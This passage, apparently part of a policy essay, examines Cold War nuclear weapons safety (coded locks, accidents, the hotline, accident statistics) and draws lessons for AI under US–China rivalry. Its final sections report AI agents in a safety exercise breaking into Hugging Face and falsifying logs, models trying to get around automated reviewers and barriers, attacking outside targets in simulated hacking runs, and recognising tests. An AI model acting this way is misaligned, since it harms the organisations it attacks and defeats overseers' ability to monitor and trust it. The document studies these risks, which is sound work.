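Ding's comparison makes it plausible that complexity matters, and it explains why governments can agree that a safety measure is desirable and still fail to pass it on, which a purely political account would miss. But it cannot show how much complexity matters compared with everything else in the last column. The simplest measures also came first, when locks were fairly crude, so the effect of complexity is hard to separate from the effect of time.

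Ding chose the cases, and in all of them the United States was the possible supplier. The cases don't show how often a government had useful safety knowledge and never considered sharing it, which was probably far more common than considering it. For instance, Sandia developed strong links and weak links from the late 1960s on, and there is no known effort to describe them to Soviet engineers at the time. A larger comparison would need to include such cases.

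None of the four cases involves two real rivals sharing a complex device during a tense period, though such a case would be especially useful. The safest conclusion is that rivals can tell each other about simple measures without giving up much, and that contact between engineers makes more ambitious sharing easier, though a political scandal may end that contact.

### Agreements to talk

The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with agreements to keep each other informed. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and both leaders sometimes made public broadcasts to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It used teletype rather than the red telephone shown in popular films, because written messages give leaders time to think and make translation mistakes less likely. Each government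 was responsible for delivering messages to its leader promptly.

The Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971 went further. It required each country to:

- maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, as it saw fit;
- notify the other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war;
- notify the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk;
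- give advance notice of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other country.

The first duty was the closest the two rivals came to a treaty obligation to keep their weapons safe, but neither could inspect the other's safeguards. Under the notification duties, each government judged for itself what could lead to war. While the agreement was in force, Brezhnev considered NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 a tremendous danger, but American officials did not. The agreement did not apply to third countries, so it could not have required Norway to announce the rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995.

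In September 1987, the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, with their own communication links. The centres exchange routine notices, including the warnings of missile launches that the 1971 agreement requires, and leave emergencies to the hotline. Daily use also helps staff notice quickly when a link fails.

None of the three agreements has an expiry date, and as of 2026 neither government is known to have withdrawn from any of them, but they have much less to support them than they once did. In 2023, Russia stopped sending most of its notices under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia still used the risk reduction channel in November 2024 to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. That same week,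 the Kremlin's spokesman said the special line between the two presidents was not in use.

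## What drove safety across the cases, and how much the record can prove

The United States fixed some known dangers in its nuclear forces within a year or two and left others unfixed for more than fifteen. Each delay in the table starts roughly when someone responsible for the weapons understood the problem.

| Case | Immediate trigger | Who pushed for safety | Who resisted or delayed it | Years from known problem to remedy | Part rivalry played |
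|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Two designers' doubts about old tests, 1959 | Los Alamos | Nobody openly, but delivery dates and the test moratorium got in the way | About 1 for the B28; most of a decade for the W47 | Created the demand for light warheads and hurried them into service |
| Locks in Europe | Congressional visit to allied bases, 1960 | Congress, Agnew, Kennedy | Parts of the military | About 2 for the first locks; over 20 for better ones on some weapons | Put the weapons there at high readiness, and helped to pay for the locks |
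| Minuteman launch control | Civilian questions about the design, 1960–61 | Pentagon civilians, Fletcher's committee | Air Force missile office, over schedule and cost | Perhaps 1 or 2 for the enable switch; about 14 for an outside code | Created the demand for launch within minutes, and the deadline |
| Airborne alert | Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule crashes | Sandia's engineers, McNamara | Strategic Air Command, Joint Chiefs | 7 | Supplied the original reason for the flights |
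| Cuban missile crisis | Soviet missiles in Cuba | Individual officers, and leaders on both sides | Commanders who dispersed armed fighters | Probably under 1 for the Duluth alarm; unknown for the altered Minuteman controls | Caused the alert, but also frightened leaders into caution |
| Strong links and safer explosives | Burned circuit boards, from 1968 | Peurifoy, Stevens and colleagues | Some Sandia managers, the Air Force, the Pentagon, the Navy | 8 or 9 for new bombs; over 15 for the SRAM-A | Paid for new designs and put them ahead of repairs |
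| False alarms | Test data in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980 | Congress and its auditors, NORAD | Fragmented management | About 1 for separate testing; no remedy for the short time to decide | Made every minute count |
| Soviet custody and Perimeter | Distrust of officers, fear of losing the leadership | Communist Party, General Staff | Supporters of a fully automatic system | Unknown | Put warheads on silo missiles and made a backup seem necessary |
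| Sharing with the adversary | Cuban missile crisis | McNaughton and a few other officials | Americans who thought fear kept Moscow cautious | Under 1 for the hotline; many for Soviet locks | Gave each country a reason to want the other's weapons safe, and a reason for secrecy |

The United States faced the same opponent throughout, so rivalry alone cannot explain why some fixes took much longer than others. Remedies came quickly when a fault kept the military from using a weapon it wanted, or when somebody who outranked the weapon's owners took up the problem. The Strategic Air Command needed a safer B28 before it could fly the bomb normally, and Kennedy wanted locks on the weapons in Europe. The Mark 39 bomb and the SRAM-A missile remained usable despite their faults, so the Air Force lost nothing by waiting unless there was an accident.

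Designers found many of the faults. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission took one type of bomb out of service because radio or radar signals might have defeated a safety part. Stevens says it was a hallmark of the American programme that designers started refits without waiting for the military to complain. But he admits that designers did not fully appreciate the danger from accidents until about 1967, partly, he says, because nobody at Sandia had the job of being the "conscience" of weapon design.

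### Hazard, money, delay and reform

Rivalry's largest effect was creating the hazards. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter recognized this in 1958, while arguing that American forces had to be able to survive a surprise attack. Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), a collection on newer nuclear powers, quotes his warning that greater alertness, dispersal and mobility would raise the risk of an "unintended act of war". He thought the increase was significant, but smaller than the reduction in the risk of a deliberate attack. He may have been right about the armed bombers in the air in 1959, but his argument was much weaker for those still flying in 1965.

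Rivalry also led governments to fund the laboratories that invented the remedies, although most of the improvements reached the stockpile through new weapons. In a less hostile world, governments would have spent less on safety but would also have had fewer dangerous weapons to make safe, so this funding was not clearly a benefit of rivalry.

Competition with the Soviet Union clearly caused some of the delays. The Navy wanted Polaris at sea in 1960, the Air Force wanted Minuteman in 1962, and the Navy later wanted eight large warheads on each Trident missile. Competition explains much less about the SRAM-A, where managers worried about money and embarrassment, or about the Mark 39 safety kits that nobody had installed.

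Rivalry appears least often as a motive for reform. It worked best when safety made a weapon more useful, as with the B28, or allowed the United States to deploy more weapons, as with the locks in Europe. But this incentive gives commanders no reason to fix a weapon they can use anyway. The other motive, fear of the opponent's accidents, led to McNaughton's speech and several agreements to exchange information, but to no shared hardware during the Cold War.

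### Britain, China and Pakistan

Britain faced the same Soviet threat as the United States but relied on much simpler locks. By 1977 it had a stock of 270 WE 177 bombs, according to Walker's *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2019). Naval crews kept the keys that armed these bombs in a safe inside another safe, under a two-man rule.

The key itself provided little security. A BBC investigation found that the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a bicycle-lock key until 1998 (Smith, 2007, *British nukes were protected by bike locks*). In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the defence secretary that nuclear weapons needed "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might disobey clear orders. American Air Force officers had taken similar offence at the "goofproofer".

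Britain faced the Soviet threat but did not adopt coded locks, so the threat alone was not enough to produce them. The United States adopted its locks because it feared losing weapons to allies, whereas British crews mostly handled British bombs. Britain also had no equivalent of Holifield's committee, which had its own experts and the power to inspect bases. Nobody misused a British bomb, but this does not prove that the keys were good enough, because a lock makes a difference only when someone tries to get past it.

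China accepted much lower readiness. For about half a century it kept roughly 200 warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, according to Defence24's *Launch on warning*. A few extra minutes of warning would not have affected that plan. China's rivals were far stronger, so a weak position does not force a country to keep its weapons on alert.

Storing warheads apart from missiles has its own dangers. According to The Washington Times (2026), China keeps much of its stock at a central depot near Baoji and in a crisis would send warheads by road, rail or sometimes air to six other bases, then to missile brigades. An enemy might attack the depot before the warheads left. Crews would also be moving warheads when they were most hurried and frightened.

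The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that China probably still stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, with possible exceptions for submarines and exercises. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that about 34 Chinese warheads are deployed, compared with roughly 1,800 each for the United States and Russia. But China has probably put missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It is moving toward higher readiness as its rivalry with the United States grows, as one would expect if rivalry creates the hazard.

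Pakistan borders a stronger rival and also has a serious fear of theft at home. Narang and Sagan write that it relies on the threat of using nuclear weapons first, and they doubt that an unstable government with limited money can manage such weapons safely. In 2019 India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory, the first time one nuclear power had done this to another. Pakistan therefore has good reason to keep some weapons ready. It says it has developed coded locks, but the fear of extremists explains them at least as well as the rivalry with India does. Too little is public about how Pakistan handles its warheads for its case to settle the argument either way.

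### What lower readiness could have replaced

Suppose that the crash of a bomber carrying an old bomb had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Flying a tenth as many armed bombers would have cut the danger by a factor of ten. Fitting bombs with strong links that lowered the chance to one in a million would have cut it by a factor of a thousand. On these numbers, a good safety device reduces the danger much more than a moderate cut in flights does.

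However, the Strategic Air Command could stop airborne alert flights in a day, and did so after Thule, while strong links did not enter service until 1976 or 1977. Ending the flights also removed the danger from airborne alert completely, which no device could do. Nobody could confirm that the links reduced the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident to one in a million.

Keeping warheads or arming plugs in storage would have replaced most of the new controls on Minuteman and the weapons in Europe. A faulty computer chip would also have been far less dangerous for a country that did not plan to launch on warning.

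One-point safety and less sensitive explosives would have mattered even if warheads had been stored apart from their missiles, because a sealed-pit warhead has plutonium inside its explosive. A fire in the depot or a truck crash on the way to a missile base could still scatter the plutonium.

### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island reactor accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly leads to another. Extra safety devices may not help much because they also make the system more complex.

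Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They found that these organizations put safety first, kept backups, trained constantly, let junior staff stop an operation, and learned from small mistakes. This view became known as high reliability theory.

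In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces and concluded that Perrow's fit better. He added the political argument that military units have goals besides safety, and that people who expect blame hide their mistakes, so the organization does not learn from them. The altered evidence at Malmstrom is an example of such hiding.

An incident in 1962 supports both theories. A crew unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an alert aircraft at an overseas base and found that a safety switch in each had moved to "armed". According to Stevens, an engineer in his own division named Paul Souder took seven months to find the cause. A loose nut had connected a disused heating circuit to an arming line in the aircraft, bypassing the control that was supposed to block it. Perrow would have expected this kind of connection, but tracing it was the kind of learning that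 La Porte and Roberts admired.

Thule fits Perrow's theory well, because the crash of a bomber that was supposed to confirm an attack could itself have looked like an attack. The test data that caused false warnings of attack in 1962 and 1979 fit it too. The officers who recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes fit high reliability theory, as does the grounding of the B28. So does the attitude in Sandia's 1961 safety review, which discussed equipment failures that engineers "never assumed to be negligible", as quoted by the National Security Archive.

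Goldsboro is a poor example of either, because what happened is easy to understand. The bomb had too few safeguards that did not depend on the fall. The SRAM-A fits only Sagan's political argument, because the people who left it on alert knew well that it was dangerous.

This record makes it hard to disprove either theory. A believer in high reliability can point out that the last switch at Goldsboro worked, and a follower of Perrow can reply that this was luck. But the cases suggest when each theory is more useful. People did well when they had time to stop and check, and high readiness took that time away. Rivalry therefore made normal accidents more likely by tightening coupling, even where it did not make the equipment more complex.

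### How many accidents there were

The usual figure of 32 American nuclear weapons accidents, or "broken arrows" in military terminology, depends heavily on definitions. The Pentagon's first list, in 1968, had 17 accidents, and the count rose to 27 by 1977 and 32 by 1980 (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014, *How Many Broken Arrows?*).

The Pentagon's summaries, which the Center for Defense Information reprinted in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), explain some of the changes. Researchers went back through the records in the winter of 1980–81 and applied the definition then in use, which covered fires, contamination, lost weapons and public hazards as well as explosions. The list therefore includes a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two nuclear capsules but no bombs. It leaves out a warhead that fell eight feet aboard a Navy ship in 1966, which the researchers classed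 as an "incident".

Other omissions are harder to defend. Maggelet and Oskins point to four omitted accidents in 1962, during launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific. Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of American nuclear accidents, describes another in Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). In January 1961, fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter at Lakenheath, an American base in England, and firefighters put out the flames before the explosive could detonate. The Pentagon also left out the four armed bombs of 1962 because it did not consider the event an accident.

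Schlosser obtained a much longer list, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, dated October 1967. He counts about 1,000 events in it for the ten years from 1957, many of them trivial. His book also reports at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents involving 1,250 weapons between 1950 and 1968, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

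Another well-known figure, 1,200, comes from a 1970 report for Sandia. It counts the weapons involved, as Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) makes clear, but is sometimes mistaken for the number of incidents.

### What zero detonations can show

The Pentagon has said that no American weapon has ever produced even a partial nuclear explosion by accident. If each accident had the same chance *p* of causing one, and accidents were independent, the chance of *n* accidents without an explosion would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest value of *p* consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

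| What is counted | Number | Upper limit on the chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| Official accidents in which a nuclear explosion was possible | 16 | 17% |
| All official accidents | 32 | 8.9% |
| Significant accidents and incidents, 1950–68 | 700 | 0.43% |
| Weapons involved, using the 1970 figure | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Accidents needed to support one in a million | About 3 million | 0.0001% |

The top row uses Schlosser's judgment that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, usually because the core was not in the bomb. Leaving out those 16 nearly doubles the limit.

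These are upper limits, so the real chance may have been far lower. But it is hardly possible to distinguish a good design from a mediocre one using this record. Thirty-two accidents would almost certainly cause no nuclear explosion if the chance was one in a million per accident, and would still cause none about 97 percent of the time if it was one in a thousand. Even 700 incidents at that higher rate would have about an even chance of causing none.

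The larger numbers also make the record look more informative than it is. A dented warhead on a ship's deck is a much weaker test than a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft. Several bombs in the same crash are not independent tests, since the same fire or impact may damage all of them. The weapons also changed over the years, so engineers can learn little about a 1980 bomb from an accident with a 1950 bomb.

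The average risk per incident can be low even if a few incidents were very dangerous. Suppose that 690 of the 700 incidents had no chance of causing a nuclear explosion and the other ten each had a 5 percent chance. The average would be 0.07 percent, well under the limit in the table, but the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been 40 percent.

### What near misses add

Near misses are more useful than the total because they show which safeguards failed. Engineers can estimate how often an accident leaves only one safeguard and how often that safeguard fails. If two of the 32 accidents left a single switch, and such a switch failed once in a hundred times, the chance of a nuclear detonation per accident would be one in 1,600, about 600 times the limit that Walske set in 1968. The two accidents and the switch's failure rate are invented for illustration, but engineers could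 have investigated the real figures without waiting for a detonation.

This method has weaknesses too. Nobody knows exactly how many accidents left only one safeguard to prevent a detonation, and a switch that works in a laboratory may not work in a burning aircraft. Crews also failed to record many mistakes. A weapons designer told Schlosser about technicians in Florida who accidentally charged the firing circuit of an atomic bomb and were terrified that it would go off. If people mainly report the mistakes they cannot hide, the files may omit the most embarrassing near misses.

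### Why the absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on threats to the whole planet, points out that no one can observe that their own species has died out. A long record of survival can therefore make disasters that cause extinction look rarer than they are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model of asteroid impacts and similar events to show how this leads to overconfidence.

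The size of the effect depends on how many people the disaster would kill. If half of all possible Cold Wars ended in a nuclear war, and those histories had only a tenth as many people left to look back as the others, only one in eleven of all the people looking back would have a nuclear war in their past. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and a real nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. But the absence of a nuclear war is clearly weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

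A single accidental explosion would create much less survivorship bias. If the bomb at Goldsboro had detonated, it might have killed a great many people, but nearly everyone in the world would have survived. Suppose an explosion left 99 percent as many people to look back. By the same calculation, 49.7 percent of all those looking back would have an explosion in their past, compared with the true figure of 50 percent. The bias would be larger only if leaders mistook the explosion for an attack and started a war.

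The absence of nuclear war also has possible explanations unrelated to safety devices. Narang and Sagan discuss fear of retaliation, crises whose stakes were too low to justify using nuclear weapons, moral opposition to the weapons, and the small number of countries that had them. Incidents such as the false alarms and the B-59 confrontation are better evidence about the risk of accidental war, because historians can examine what kept each one from leading to war.

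## What the record suggests for AI developed under great-power competition

People who work on AI policy use the nuclear record for different purposes. Jason Matheny, later president of RAND, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". The phrase suggests a built-in control that would stop a dangerous system from operating until an authorized person approved. Matheny also served on the US National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 final report urged the United States to affirm that only people could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The United States and China agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

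Other writers use Cold War history to argue about speed. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, consider the race to build AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection with RAND.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and faced repeated crises. She fears a similar period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, and argues that faster progress might be safer if rivals could observe it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies and countries will cut corners to be first.

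Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps assumes that full general AI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there is no long period of uncertainty to shorten, and going faster would mainly reduce the time for safety work.

The Cuban missile crisis supports Kreps's argument, since Kennedy did not know about the Soviet tactical warheads on the island. But the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened when both countries had satellites that could photograph each other's silos. Each country could target the other's missiles more easily because it knew their exact locations, which gave leaders a reason to fire their own missiles quickly.

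### A model of a dangerous race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, uses game theory to study when states deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. In the model, two states compete to be the first to use the technology successfully. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each state may learn more over time, and one that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

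Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. The variable *e*, called "enmity", measures how badly a state minds its rival winning.

In a simplified case, a state is behind and is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best AI system, there is a 50 percent chance that the attempt fails harmlessly and the rival wins. The other 50 percent is divided between victory and disaster. Victory is worth 0, disaster −1 and losing to the rival −*e*. If the chance of disaster is *d*, waiting is worth −*e* and deploying is worth −*d* − 0.5*e*, so the state deploys when *d* is less than half of *e*.

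| Enmity | Chance of disaster if it deploys | Value of waiting | Value of deploying | What the state does | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | −0.30 | −0.35 | Waits | 0% |
| 0.3 | 14% | −0.30 | −0.29 | Deploys | 14% |
| 0.6 | 20% | −0.60 | −0.50 | Deploys | 20% |
| 0.6 | 14% | −0.60 | −0.44 | Deploys | 14% |

When enmity is 0.3, engineers who cut the risk from 20 to 14 percent make a disaster more likely, because the state then deploys a technology it would otherwise have held back. This effect is called risk compensation. When enmity is 0.6, the state would have deployed anyway, so the same work makes a disaster less likely.

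Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern in their full model. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful versions if the risk of each attempt is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back until it catches up. Above 20 percent, both can wait, and they use only the safer version if they draw level. These are the least dangerous outcomes consistent with the states' incentives, so real rivals might do worse.

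In this model, greater hostility between the two states never makes the race safer, but a narrower technological gap sometimes does. The trailing state will gamble on safety if it badly wants to win and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of success. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can get the same performance more safely. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little chance of success, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up.

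Parts of the Cold War fit this well. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States in 1962, and sending missiles to Cuba looks like the gamble of a capable state that was behind. China, which was much further behind, kept its warheads in storage. Kennedy's decision to resume weapons deliveries to allied forces once locks for them were on the way resembles risk compensation.

However, the model's race ends when somebody wins or causes a disaster, while the nuclear arms race went on for four decades without either. The model also treats each state as one careful decision-maker, so it cannot explain why nobody had installed the safety kits for the Mark 39 bomb. It is much more useful for thinking about what rivalry encourages leaders to do than for predicting how long a known fault will go unfixed.

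### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Kreps wants rivals to be able to see signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power they use. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners on safety when they learn they are close.

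Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the same three authors found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that openness was dangerous under a wide range of conditions, but their model assumed that any lead guaranteed victory.

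This matters for Kreps's proposal because the United States and China may be fairly close in AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If a small lead could bring lasting dominance, letting each country see how close the other was might make the race more dangerous.

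The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, doubts that even general AI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. If he is right, a lead in AI may be less decisive than governments fear, and Kreps's case for openness is stronger. But Karl Mueller, also a contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought a small lead would be decisive would still have a reason to hurry.

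### Using systems before anyone understands their faults

During the Cold War, deadlines often put weapons into service while engineers still had doubts about them. Brundage sees something similar in the AI industry. He wrote in 2025 that outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Most of the competitive pressure is commercial, since the three companies compete for customers whatever China does.

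The best-known AI accident of 2026 happened during testing. In July, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that used OpenAI models to carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been taking part in a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

The incident resembles the false alarm of November 1979, when simulated data entered NORAD's live warning system, because in both cases a test reached real systems. It is not a clear case of releasing a product too early, since the agents were in an exercise and not on sale.

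The breach alone does not show why the exercise was so badly contained. Commercial pressure or competition with China may have left the organizers less time to secure it, but a simple engineering mistake would explain the poor containment equally well.

### Reform after accidents and warnings

By May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, because of its power and unpredictability, according to the Los Angeles Times. In this clear act of restraint, the company responded to what the model might do, much as Los Alamos acted on two designers' doubts in 1959 before any accident had proved them right.

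The effect of the breach itself is harder to judge. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that by late September, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter AI regulation for weeks. Some of them may have had the breach in mind, but a call for reform can go unanswered for a long time, as it did when the SRAM-A stayed on alert for more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

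Commercial pressure can work against safety or in favor of it. A company that holds back a model may lose sales to a competitor, but customers are unlikely to want a model that attacks other companies. The Strategic Air Command had a similar reason to want a safer B28 bomb, because it could not fly the old version normally.

Rivalry between states is easier to see in the government's position. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Cold War commanders made much the same argument when they objected to locks that might slow a launch. Trump may have had other reasons to avoid regulation and used China as a convenient justification, but if he meant what he said, rivalry delayed safety rules.

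### A channel for AI accidents

The United States and China have tried to talk about AI risks for several years. The Los Angeles Times reported that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally" saw American proposals to limit a technology as a trap.

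Interest revived in May 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments. The Hugging Face breach came two months later, so it cannot have started the talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on September 20 and left chip export controls out of it. Five days later, after Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

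ChinaTechNews.com quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text to AI.

Little is known about how the channel will work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, thought one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent accessing computers in either country without authorization. He said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be. As of November 17, official statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

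Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China said they had promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said more generally that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Days earlier, the United States had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

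Rivalry between states gives them a reason to talk but also makes talking harder. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Sandia's engineers similarly warned in 1959 that a nuclear accident might look like the start of a war. In either case, a quick and believable explanation would help, even between governments that were competing hard.

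Without an agreed threshold, the AI channel could have the same problem as the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement, which left each government to judge what was serious enough to report. A channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave out other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, and the channel would not have required anyone to tell the Australians.

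Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If Ding is right that simple safety measures are easier to share than complex ones, exchanging these methods will be harder than sending alerts. The details and results of a test could reveal a model's abilities and weaknesses to a rival, though a general description reveals little.

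## Where the comparison between warheads and AI systems fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they largely agree on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is software, it changes very fast, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it helps to know when a nuclear remedy would fail for AI. Most of these differences make AI harder to keep safe under rivalry, but a few make it easier.

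### A system that may recognize a test

When Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards, the boards charred as they would have in a real fire. But an AI agent picks its own steps toward a goal, and it may pick different ones if something suggests it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for measuring how reliably leading models recognize tests and how easy particular tests are to spot.

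Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, could not rule out that the model's awareness partly explained why it rarely deceived anyone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge another leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

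OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable public model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test result | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unwanted outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a rule about when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
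| Drew a serious flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Mentioned a possible test during that coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI made several of these tests deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Astra behaved better than Sol throughout, but its written reasoning mentioned a possible test more than three times as often. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still drew about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, although a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and about half of the runs at the highest reasoning setting mentioned a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

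Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was fake. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was real. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated and then exceeded their instructions.

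The effect of test awareness may also depend on its type. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour depends on what it takes the test to be about, so a single awareness rate can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can also mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

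Software has one great advantage over warheads because developers can test it over and over. Sandia could never have put three million warheads through accidents to confirm a one-in-a-million limit, but developers can feasibly run an AI system three million times. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm this would do. By the same arithmetic as for nuclear accidents, the true rate of falsification in that situation is probably below about one in 6,700. However, this figure is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and evaluation awareness puts that in doubt.

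Nuclear forces also included people, who did react to safeguards, as the altered missiles at Malmstrom suggest. An AI agent is more like a launch officer than a warhead in this respect, so the two-person rule may be a better guide than the strong link. OpenAI's coding tool already uses a similar check, in which a second model reviews certain risky commands before they run. But if both models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and the second will add less protection than its own error rate suggests.

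Rivalry makes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, more dangerous because realistic tests take time to build and run. A company that wants to release a model before its competitors has a reason to accept reassuring results from the tests it has already run.

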